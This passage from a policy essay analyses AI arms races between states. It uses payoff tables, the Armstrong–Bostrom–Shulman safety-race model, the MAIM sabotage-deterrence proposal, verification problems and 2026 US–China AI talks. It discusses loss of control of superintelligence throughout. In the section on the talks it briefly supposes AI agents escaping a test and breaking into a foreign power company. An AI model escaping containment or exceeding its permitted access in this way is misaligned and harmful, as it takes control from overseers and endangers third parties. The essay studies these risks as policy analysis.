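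Katzke and Futerman turn this into a dilemma for a state racing to superintelligence. If its rivals can steal the research, they keep pace and the race achieves little. If they can't steal it, they may attack the project, because they would otherwise face a decisive strategic advantage. They see three ways out, none of them comfortable:

- The rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing, and there is no need to hurry.
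- The leader hides its progress. This would be difficult, because rivals can watch for new data centres, energy use, chip purchases and the movements of researchers.
- The rivals think they have a good chance of winning, so they don't attack. In that case the race is close, and the leader has no spare time to spend on safety.

The dilemma undermines the idea that a leader can simply hurry and keep what it gains, though it leaves out some possible outcomes. A rival might steal part of the research and still finish a year behind, and a government that failed to steal a model might negotiate rather than bomb a data centre.

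### Whether coming second is worse than the added risk

A simple calculation shows what this premise requires. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth 0.4, and a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an AI that nobody can control, is worth 0. If neither state races, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first, and each expects

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70.

If one state races alone, its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, but its haste causes a catastrophe with probability r. It then expects

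(1 − r) × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = (1 − r) × 0.82.

This is more than 0.70 as long as the added risk, r, is below about 0.146, so a state gains by racing alone up to that point. If the rival responds by racing too, the chance of winning goes back to 50 per cent, and each state expects only (1 − r) × 0.70, which is less than the 0.70 it would expect if neither raced.

The table shows what "we" can expect, assuming that the added risk is the same whether one state races or both do.

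| | Added risk of 10 points | Added risk of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only we race | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Only the rival races | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Both race | 0.63 | 0.56 |

When the added risk is 10 points, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up with 0.63, although both would have preferred 0.70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the added risk is 20 points, racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, but a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it were confident enough that the other would. A greater danger can therefore make cooperation easier, if both governments recognise it.

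The result depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. Racing alone is worthwhile up to about 25 points of added risk if losing is worth 0.1, but only up to about 4 points if losing is worth 0.8. A government that expects the winner to impose a permanent dictatorship on the world will choose something like 0.1. A value of 0.8 seems closer for a state that has a secure nuclear deterrent and would merely have worse drones for a few years. Copying also lowers the limit. If haste raises the chance of winning only to 55 per cent because of theft, the limit is about 4 points even when losing is worth 0.4.

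Fifteen percentage points is an enormous risk by older standards. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that some Manhattan Project scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project, set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The calculation above also leaves out everyone who isn't racing. A loss of control could kill people in Brazil or Kenya, but their governments have no chance of winning the race, so those governments would reject the bargain at almost any level of risk.

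### How rivals talk each other out of safety

The table treats the added risk as fixed, but governments and companies choose how much risk to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice. They assumed that n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and their model works as follows:

1. Each team has an ability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
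2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. In the example above, losing was worth 0.4, so the enmity was 0.6.

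Suppose first that no team knows how able anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. It also costs something, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost are equal when

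s = μ / (e × n).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 0.6 and μ = 1, s is 0.83, so the chance of disaster is 17 per cent.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to other cases, all with an enmity of 0.6. The columns differ in what the teams know about their abilities.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own ability | All know everyone's ability |
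|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Two teams, μ = 3 | 0% | 9% | 19% |

More teams and greater enmity make the race more dangerous in most cases. The last row shows that the danger falls when ability counts for more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, information can increase the danger. A team that knows it is weak will drop precautions to compensate, and a team that sees a rival close behind will do the same. Uncertainty about the balance of power can lead to war, so arms control inspections could make war less likely, but they could also reveal that two states were level and tempt both to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes agreements harder to reach.

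The model's percentages aren't forecasts, because it leaves out theft, war and negotiation and assumes a single winner whose success ends the contest. That assumption fits superintelligence better than drones. The model's main contribution is to show that teams can end up taking large risks even when none of them is reckless. In most of its cases, building trust and merging projects would each reduce those risks.

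### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race a bad idea. If the first state to develop it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and governments understand this, three dangers follow.

War becomes more likely, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

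An AI that could defeat every army in the world would be more dangerous to lose control of than a weaker one. Losing control would also be more likely, because the AI could gain such a military lead only by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Winning is also worth less than it seems. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, an official or a part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup far easier. A democracy that built the system quickly and in secret would have had no chance to decide who should control it, and the race would have endangered the democratic government it was supposed to protect.

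In the payoff example, an advocate can justify more risk by assigning a lower value to losing. Katzke and Futerman reply that whatever makes losing so terrible also raises r and lowers the value of winning. If a decisive advantage moves the value of losing from 0.4 to 0.1, racing alone is worthwhile with up to 25 points of added risk instead of 15, but the added risk may also rise by more than 10 points. They can't show that it does, because they don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

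They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (Their table prints these last two the other way round, but only this order matches their description.) If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

10q > 2q + (1 − q),

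which means when q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Such a state needs very little trust, so inspections could be far from perfect. The conclusion depends on the numbers, however. In the payoff example with 20 points of added risk, a state should hold back only if it is about 69 per cent sure that the rival will. With 10 points, no amount of trust is enough.

Katzke and Futerman give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the world. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it. They reply that an agreement could lower the 20 per cent, which is reasonable, but the argument then depends on whether such an agreement is possible.

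The argument that the race defeats itself is strong but not conclusive, and it doesn't apply to ordinary military AI. Better drones wouldn't threaten a rival's existence, so they give the rival little reason to start a war and the country in the lead little reason to accept a large risk.

### Whether nothing else would work

The case for racing holds only if no alternative, even an imperfect one, would do better than a race in which both sides run.

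One alternative to racing is to slow the rival down. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that two Chinese ministries opposed the move. Chip controls can lengthen a lead without anyone skipping a test, but they also look hostile, and the rival can retaliate. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China has threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

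Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals disable the project before it finishes. Knowing this, no state tries. The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies gather information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training, so that the finished model disappoints.
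3. Open cyberattacks hit the data centre's cooling system or its power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centre itself.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to each other, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They object to the bid for a monopoly, not to military competition in general, and want the United States to adopt AI weapons and make its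 own chips.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the scheme in a 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out changes it would need before it could deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. If they couldn't, the threat would rest on missiles, and it's hard to believe that a government would fire missiles at a nuclear power to stop a training run. Katzke and Futerman describe almost the same attacks as one of the main ways a race could lead to war. The disagreement is mainly about whether an attack on a data centre would stay limited, and no government has tried one against a nuclear-armed rival for this purpose.

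Identifying the right target is another problem. Suppose that one large data centre in 50 houses a dangerous project. Intelligence services recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. The share of suspected sites that are really dangerous is then

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27,

so almost three attacks in four would hit the wrong place. Inspections would improve these odds, but states that allowed good inspections would be well on the way to an agreement. Sabotage also suits a single huge training run better than the abilities that armies most need. A rival can't disable lifelong learning that takes place in thousands of drones and dozens of repair workshops by cutting the power to one building.

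Verified limits are the traditional alternative to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic because, without verification, each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to know that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. This is easiest when the controlled technology looks different from its civilian counterparts and isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

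Ordinary military AI fails on both counts. A drone's recognition software looks much like the software in a factory camera, and an inspector who could examine it closely enough to judge its common sense would also learn how to fool it. A project to build superintelligence might pass, because with today's methods it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features on the chips could add further checks. Verification may become harder, though, because training could spread across many smaller sites, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification therefore looks most feasible for superintelligence, where the stakes are highest, but only for a limited time.

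### The calls to slow down and the talks with China

In September 2026 leading figures in the AI industry asked for a slower pace. Amodei, who two years earlier had wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. But a pause by American companies alone could last only until foreign competitors caught up.

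President Trump refused, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Rendall and colleagues note that critics of regulation, including the administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. The premise is therefore partly circular. If a government declines to try an agreement because it expects its rival to race, nobody finds out whether an agreement would have worked.

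On 25 September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using its new name for all AI, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The talks therefore aren't specifically about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

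US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of cooperation might succeed even if other measures fail, since no state gains when its rival loses control of an AI. The incident channel has a more immediate use. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack, if Beijing believed the caller.

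Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. The same day, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

Bessent reported the most concrete result, telling CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

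Bessent's two phrases differ in scope. Taken literally, his wording about "any" decision would forbid drones that choose which trucks to attack. Directive 3000.09 allows such drones after review, and Russia has probably already fielded them. His wording about "major" actions might allow them and restrict little beyond the launch of a war. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
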